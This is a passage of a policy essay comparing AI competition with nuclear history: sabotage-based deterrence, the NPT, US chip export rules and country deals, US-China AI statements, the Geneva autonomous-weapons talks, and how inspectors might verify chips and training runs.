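Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles a preventive attack on a nuclear programme more than mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, and neither side has to judge how far the other's research has got. Under MAIM, a state has to make that judgement, because it must sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival gains a dominant lead. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the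 United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iraq responded to the bombing by starting a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and Iran replaced its centrifuges. Neither country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Much of the criticism concerns what would trigger an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to watch one another's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether it is training a chatbot or something that would give its owner a decisive lead, and a better training method might require no new buildings for satellites to detect.

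A rough calculation shows why the trigger matters so much. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would give it a decisive lead, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, and e the chance that sabotage would start a war. If being dominated costs L and a war costs W, sabotage looks worthwhile when

p × s × L > e × W

If L and W are both 100, s is 50% and e is 20%, sabotage looks worthwhile only when p is above 40%. No government can measure p, so two governments looking at the same buildings could decide differently. If one puts p at 10% and the other puts it at 60%, only the second attacks.

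It is also doubtful whether sabotage would work. An attacker can destroy a data centre, but the owner may have copies of the model's weights elsewhere and can train again in another one. Sabotage therefore only delays a project, and the delay will probably get shorter as states spread their data centres out, harden them or put them underground. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage an attack. These measures would make a state's AI project safer, but they would also weaken MAIM, which only works if every project stays vulnerable. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but by then they had lived with it for decades.

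The most serious worry is escalation, because a missile attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. It might not lead to nuclear war. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's drones destroyed Russian nuclear bombers in June 2025, though those two countries were already fighting. Secret sabotage is less provocative, but Mueller points out that the victim may not know who did it, in which case it can't deter the attacker.

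MAIM might still discourage an open sprint for AI dominance, because a government planning one would have to expect rivals to sabotage it. It gives states less protection against a project that looks commercial. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks after AGI arrives, a nuclear-armed state also has less reason to risk a war to stop a rival from building it.

### A weapon kept in reserve and a tool in daily use

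No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though in 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo gradually developed, so that American leaders came to see using the bomb as wrong as well as risky. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain their restraint, she points out, because the United States also held back when its enemy had no nuclear weapons.

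The taboo on using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60% said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. But officials have kept to the taboo so far, and other states have counted on it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, even though Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons.

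There is no taboo against using AI in war like the one against using nuclear weapons. Armies have used it to pick targets in Gaza and to guide drones in Ukraine, so a threat to use it is easy to believe. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, AI should be better than the bomb for forcing concessions from other states, since a state can use it on a small scale and with little harm to itself. It can also help troops seize ground, which a nuclear weapon can't. But armies could already do most of the harm it threatens with artillery and aircraft, so a government that would give in to AI-guided drones would probably also have given in to enough ordinary ones.

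A government can cut off a customer without violence. In June 2026, an American order closed two of Anthropic's models to foreigners. The order was not an attempt to coerce anyone, but it showed how quickly a government could cut off access. The United States came closer to using this power as a threat in March 2025, when it stopped sending weapons to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence with it. Ukraine also lost access to some commercial satellite images. Within about a week it had accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help.

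That is probably the best recent example of a weaker state giving way because a supplier cut off information. But it is poor evidence about AI, because the weapons may have mattered more. Ukraine also gave up rather little, since Russia did not accept the same ceasefire.

A supplier loses this power if the customer can go elsewhere. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's servers. Each cut-off also gives other customers a reason to find a second supplier. Threats to cut off AI, much like threats to cut off oil or bank loans, are therefore often useful and occasionally painful, but they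 become weaker the more often a state carries them out.

Microsoft's decision also differed from anything in the nuclear record because a company made it. Washington had not asked for the cut-off, and Israel was a close US ally. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, worries more about companies than about governments. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he imagines a future in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and Amodei has a similar fear about China.

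## Does AI divide the world into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did?

Liu fears that a few owners will hold the best technology while everyone else has to use something worse. Many governments have made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. The NPT let five states keep the bomb and asked all the others not to acquire it.

### The terms of the NPT

The NPT separates haves from have-nots by a single date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). China met that deadline by about two years. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

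| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May not give them to anyone or help other states get them | May not make or accept them |
| Inspection | Not required | Required for all nuclear material |
| Peaceful technology | An "inalienable right" to it | The same right, and help from those able to give it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |

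The five even promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a low price. Nobody took them up on it.

The hierarchy is hard to change from inside. An amendment needs a majority of all members, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto it. A country can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave countries without the bomb some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

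The NPT's promise of disarmament talks has no deadline, and the nuclear-armed states still have more than 12,000 warheads. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), an article in Foreign Affairs. He asked why deterrence, if it worked for Western countries, would not work for India. He argued that nuclear weapons already protected most of the world, including countries such as Japan and South Korea that had none of their own, and that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

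Singh put much of the blame on the 1995 extension. He wrote that India could have kept its weapons option in reserve while the treaty was temporary, but that a permanent treaty made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. He also accused China, which had attacked India in 1962, of helping Pakistan with its bomb.

Some South Asians rejected this defence. An article in Himal, a magazine that covers the region, argued that India had been safer just before the tests than a decade earlier, partly because relations with China had improved. It mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent. Pakistan tested its own devices two weeks after India did, so in demanding equality with the five, India also gained a rival with the same legal status.

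The usual defence of the NPT is that a country which gives up the bomb gets the same promise from its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil had both worked on technology that could have led to a weapon, and both joined in the 1990s. Each had reason to worry about the other but little to fear from the American arsenal. Graham and Shaw (1998) credit the treaty's indefinite extension partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Thomas Graham had led the American effort to secure that extension, so he was defending his own work, but the treaty's membership of about 190 countries supports his view. Nearly all of the 113 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, to whom Singh appealed, had signed it.

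The bargain was worst for a country like India, with a nuclear-armed rival next door and no ally to protect it. Singh was right that the treaty discriminates, but most of the countries it discriminates against decided they were better off with it. India also got around its status in 2008, when the nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it civilian technology even though it had kept its bombs. A smaller market would probably not have won that exception.

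### Wealth, bombs and models

Nuclear weapons never separated advanced countries from emerging ones. In 2024 output per person was about $56,000 in Germany and $32,000 in Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, and about $2,700 in India and $1,500 in Pakistan, which do. North Korea, which also has them, is poorer still. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their own.

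A poor country that accepts hardship can build a useful nuclear arsenal, because a few dozen bombs keep most of their value even if a rival has thousands. A two-year-old AI model has lost much of its value against a new one, so such a country would find it much harder to stay near the AI frontier.

The money and machinery behind AI are very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have together received less than a fifth of the world's AI compute since 2022. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford looked at which AI chips nine large cloud companies offered customers, and where. They found the chips in only 32 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the sites. Their count leaves out private data centres and counts every site equally, whatever its size, so it is better evidence of where a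 company can rent chips close to home than of national strength.

Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from France. It uses a list kept by Epoch AI, which picks models for reasons such as record results, citations and wide use, and assigns each to its developer's country. The list probably misses some Chinese models that are little known abroad. The index ranked Britain third in private AI investment in 2024, with $4.5 billion. India received about $1.2 billion, roughly 1% of the American figure, though these figures exclude government programmes.

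Talent is spread more widely, at least by origin. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% took their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. India educated 5%, most of whom had left. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to talent now that companies publish less, but they show that a country can supply researchers without getting much AI in return.

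By these figures, two countries are far ahead of the rest. One is China, where output per person is about $13,000. Germany and Japan are much richer but have no frontier model. So at the top, AI doesn't divide advanced from emerging countries any more than the bomb did. Further down, nobody has found the AI equivalent of a small arsenal, so wealth matters more than it did for the bomb.

### Three groups of countries

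In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which tried to draw an official line between haves and have-nots. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries grew into a system that covered every country.

Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could go on buying American AI chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other adversaries could still buy almost none. Most countries fell in between, and each could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if it reached an agreement with Washington.

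Fifty thousand chips is about 24 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the base model for R1. But Elon Musk's xAI already had at least 100,000 in one data centre in Memphis, so a whole country would have had fewer chips than a single American company. The cap would have let countries use AI widely while making it hard for them to train a frontier model. There were ways around the cap. A company in the middle group could apply for a higher limit if it accepted security checks and promised not to use the chips for things like mass surveillance. American cloud companies could build in most countries, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

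This resembled the NPT in offering technology in exchange for supervision. But the NPT's members had negotiated and signed it, while the framework was an American regulation that Washington could change alone. It promised no talks about sharing the lead. The groups also cut across the nuclear line, with three of the nine nuclear-armed states in each:

- **Top group or its author:** the United States, Britain and France
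- **Middle group:** India, Pakistan and Israel
- **Bottom group:** China, Russia and North Korea

India was again among the have-nots, this time with Poland and most other members of NATO. Winter-Levy warned that such countries might see coercion in what Washington considered responsible security. He also thought the effect on most of them would be small, because few planned to build large data centres.

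Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the framework, arguing that countries in the middle would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei apparently hadn't built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips. The officials seem to have been right about the chips, and Huawei's output is still small. But countries can also turn to China for models, and those became much more attractive when DeepSeek released R1 a week after the framework was announced.

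The Trump administration dropped the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status" and promised a replacement.

### What remains of the framework

The United States no longer sorts countries into groups, but it still decides how many chips many of them may have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on rented chips requires extra licences for five countries. In it, the bureau warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion by "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Eighteen months earlier, the bureau had itself complained about countries being downgraded. Morrison Foerster notes that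 the government has also kept its claim to control advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

Washington now sets chip quotas through separate deals. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out a deal that lets Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, under rules on physical security, remote access and checks on customers. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) Two-thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies will run, and the other 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company.

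Under the framework, a middle-group country with an agreement could also have had 100,000 chips, although newer chips can do much more. The main change is how a country qualifies. Biden's officials sorted countries mostly by alliance and trust, and gave each country in the middle group the same basic cap. The Trump administration negotiates with one country at a time, which favours those with something to offer. The Department of Commerce says the chip deal followed an economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

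A system of separate deals clearly doesn't treat have-nots equally. Qatar's quota comes to one chip for every ten of its roughly three million people. India's government had gathered about 38,000 chips for its national programme by late 2025, or one for every 38,000 Indians. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Qatar's figure is a ceiling for future imports and India's leaves out chips held by private companies.

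### What the countries in between want

Most governments outside the United States and China don't expect to build the best model. They want enough chips, models and skilled people that a foreign government or company can't cut them off. In 2024 India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion that rents chips to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour and pays for models in Indian languages. Brazil announced a plan of about $4 billion the same year. South Korea agreed in October 2025 to acquire more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Swiss universities released an open model, Apertus, with its training data and methods so that others could inspect all of it.

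Most of these programmes buy chips from Nvidia, so they replace dependence on a foreign model with dependence on a foreign chip. The buyer is still better off, because an American official can stop a foreigner from using Claude within hours but can't easily retrieve chips already running in Bengaluru.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. Canada is a rich country and an American ally, yet its worry is much like the one behind Putin's button and Jaishankar's call for "indigenous tools". This suggests that the fear of dependence has spread well beyond emerging countries.

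At the United Nations, poorer countries have mainly asked for access to AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Each called for help to close the AI gap between countries, and each had well over a hundred sponsors. That year a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member.

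India made access the main theme of its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that favoured spreading AI's benefits widely. At the summit António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global fund of $3 billion to help poorer countries with skills, data and computing power. By comparison, the chips in the Qatar deal alone are worth tens of billions of dollars. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

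These demands resemble the right to peaceful technology in the NPT, but the countries making them have less to bargain with. In 1968 the nuclear powers wanted states that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Sweden, to promise not to, and had to offer something in return. A country that can't build a frontier model can't bargain with such a promise. It can offer money, electricity, minerals, data or customers. Qatar has secured an agreement with such offers, but they won't help Chad much.

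### Two sellers

The poorer countries' main advantage is that both leading powers want them as customers. The American government now promotes exports through a programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025, in which groups of companies offer a complete package, from chips to finished applications. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department received three times as many applications as it had expected, and that David Fogel, an official there, called it "a race America has to win". The department had picked 33 groups by November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of the packages, and chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority for federal finance.

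It isn't clear how many countries the AI Exports Program will reach that companies would otherwise have ignored. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme to win influence, and warn against using it to approve deals that industry would make anyway. Companies will sell to the Gulf without encouragement, but they have less reason to build in a poor country with an unreliable power supply.

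Chinese companies reach such countries with open-weight models, which cost nothing to download and little to rent. RAND (2026) used website visits to compare adoption of American and Chinese models worldwide. The Chinese share rose from about 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, although American services kept a large lead. The true Chinese share is probably higher, because website visits exclude people who run a downloaded copy or use one inside another company's product.

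Microsoft's researchers estimated that in late 2025 DeepSeek had about 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American companies restrict or refuse service in all three. The researchers also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Unlike nuclear reactors, AI models like DeepSeek's can be downloaded, so an embargo does less to keep a country from getting them.

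China has less to offer in hardware. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would use 3,000 Huawei AI chips in a national system, but her office withdrew the announcement the next day. The American government had issued guidance on the risks of using such chips six days before the announcement. A country can choose between American and Chinese models more freely than between American and Chinese chips.

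The two offers create different kinds of dependence. Customers who buy the American package may rely on American companies for everything, including permission to use it. A downloaded Chinese model is the customer's to keep, but the customer still needs chips and may have to pay for the next version. Answers from DeepSeek's models also follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Taiwan, though a customer with the weights can retrain the models.

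Washington and Moscow competed for nuclear customers in much the same way. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the United States provided research reactors to dozens of countries, including Iran and Pakistan. The Soviet Union supplied them to its allies and to countries it hoped to win over, such as Egypt and Iraq. The competition helped customers until the suppliers agreed to tighten their export rules after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

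### Blocs, clients or a ladder?

If AI were dividing the world into two blocs, countries would have to pick one and stay in it, and some are under pressure to do so. Winter-Levy reports that G42 removed Huawei's equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to get Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft. In November 2026 India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that Jacob Helberg launched after leaving the commission that had called for a new Manhattan Project.

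But India's government had also said in January 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. An Indian company can run a Chinese model on American chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and none of the governments involved has stopped it. Cold War allies could not combine nuclear protection from rival powers in this way.

The market for models is more accurately described as two suppliers, the United States and China, with many clients. This description fits chips less well, because China has few to export. It also understates the power of some clients. American companies couldn't make their models without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, even though these countries have no models that match them.

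A ladder has room for these cases. The United States and China would be at the top, followed by countries that supply essential parts or train respectable models, then those that own many imported chips, those that mainly use other people's services, and those that barely use AI at all. The trouble is that a country's rung depends on what one measures. In military AI, Turkey and Ukraine stand far higher than their frontier models would suggest, since they have none. Use gives yet another order. The figures in the last column are Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who used AI in the second half of 2025:

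| Country | Nuclear weapons | Group in the 2025 framework | Used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No | Middle | 64% |
| France | Yes | Top | 44% |
| Germany | No | Top | 29% |
| United States | Yes | Wrote the rules | 28% |
| Japan | No | Top | 19% |
| China | Yes | Bottom | 16% |
| India | Yes | Middle | 16% |

Microsoft estimated these figures from activity on its own customers' devices, then adjusted them for its market share and for how many people are online. The method is probably least reliable for China, where people use many services that Microsoft can't see. Even so, the United States ranked only 24th, which makes it hard to believe that having the best models determines who benefits from AI.

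The old division between rich and poor countries still shows more clearly in who uses AI than in who has it. Microsoft found that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 14% in the Global South, and that the gap had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. Open weights can do little about most of the causes, because even a free model is useful only to someone with electricity, an internet connection and a language the model handles well. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

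## Can the AI race be restrained as the nuclear race was?

The NPT mainly restrained countries that had no bomb. The countries with the largest arsenals took much longer to restrain themselves, and their first attempt failed.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Most of its ideas came from a State Department report that Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had helped write. Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants owned by rival governments, since the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and plants instead. Any plant in national hands would then be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

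Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and leave inspection until later.

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its territory and to stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan then broke down, only American scientists would know how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union. The American atomic test at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, in the middle of the talks, did little to build trust. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by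 ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

A different order might not have saved it, because Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945 and probably wouldn't have accepted any arrangement that left only the Americans knowing how to make one.

### From the hotline to New START

The Cuban missile crisis made the American and Soviet governments more willing to reach agreements. It also showed how slowly they communicated. One long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, with an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters.

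The test ban followed in August. It covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. It left out underground tests, because neither side could always tell a small one from an earthquake using seismographs. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. So both sides went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

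Limits on the weapons themselves came only after two other changes. By the late 1960s both countries had missiles in hardened silos and submarines that could survive a surprise attack. Neither could win by hiding a few extra missiles, and the Soviet Union no longer had to worry, as it had in 1946, that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent. The second change was that both had spy satellites, which let them photograph each other's territory without permission. Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the two countries let each other's aircraft do this, but Khrushchev had dismissed the idea as spying. In the agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide missile launchers from them.

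| Year | Agreement | Main means of checking | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | None needed | Exists in modernised form |
| 1963 | Partial test ban | Air samples, seismographs, satellites | In force |
| 1968 | NPT | International inspectors | In force |
| 1972 | SALT I, a freeze on missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| 1972 | Limits on missile defences | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
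| 1987 | Ban on medium-range land-based missiles | Inspectors at bases and factories | Ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I, cuts in long-range weapons | Satellites, shared data, inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| 2010 | New START, 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, shared data, inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

The Soviet Union first let American inspectors into its missile bases under the 1987 treaty, 41 years after Baruch's speech. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and an inspector could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Those visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

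Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's formula that nobody can win a nuclear war. But their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also had no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

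That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has the same objection to a freeze that the Soviet Union had in 1946. The two countries last held arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association did notice one hopeful sign, which was that Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

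### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have published no signed agreement that limits AI. They have only a few statements, some much firmer than others.

| Date | Subject | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of a meeting |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements by both governments, with nearly the same wording |
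| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | An American official's television interview |

Both governments reported that Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise, but neither has much reason to break it, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed in the 1980s to order retaliation if the leadership was dead, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

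In May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials favoured the talks partly because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses.

The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". Both governments said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up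 AI safety channel* (2026).

The two texts match closely except on the name. The Chinese text calls the technology AI, but the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with American descriptions of what China has accepted. The hotline memorandum at least specified the machines, whereas Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for this channel or what each side would tell the other.

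Two days after the Chinese announcement, a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and on warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

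The November understanding would matter most for war but has the weakest evidence. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives both versions.

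The first promise would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the operation. Even the first depends on what "involved" means. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested before approving it.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). The report doesn't mention military decisions or the dialogue due that month. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe a specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

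Until China confirms Bessent's account, it is an American claim about what Xi agreed to. The account may still be accurate, because leaders often say things in private that their officials leave out of a public summary.

### The decision in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, a conference in Geneva took up a similar question. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs, have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November the parties told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument on these weapons during 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

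The conference put off deciding whether the instrument on autonomous weapons would be binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported one or were open to negotiating it. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The Swiss chairman called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate binding rules.

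The experts' new task is a small step forward, because they previously had to prepare elements of a possible instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. Any one country can still block the result. The hardest word to agree on may be "autonomous". China has said for years that it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they are running, and hardly any army would want those.

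The convention has worked before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. When members failed to agree on a ban on landmines, supporters of one wrote a separate treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less acceptable, but it would leave out the countries with the most advanced ones.

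The experts in Geneva are working on weapons, so even a binding protocol would not restrict the frontier models that companies and governments train.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors work with materials they can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect whether a country has diverted 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Its inspectors seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of uranium.

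A trained AI model is a file, so it has no such physical presence. But training a large one takes chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to detect.

Governments trying to restrain the AI race could start with chips. They could register each advanced chip as it leaves TSMC's factories and require owners to account for it. Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light in the fibre allows.

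Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite photographs can show the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, but not what the chips are doing, so someone would have to go inside to check.

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check how AI chips are used in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The owner would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the log to see whether the fingerprints matched. If an owner with 100,000 chips used 1,000 of them for a forbidden purpose, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. But inspectors would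 first need to know about all 100,000 chips.

A treaty would also need a threshold above which training runs must be inspected. One candidate is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the level at which the Biden administration once required companies to report. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run at that threshold would therefore take about 29,000 chips a hundred days and use some 40 megawatts. That many chips would be difficult to hide, especially if their maker had registered them.

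### What would escape them

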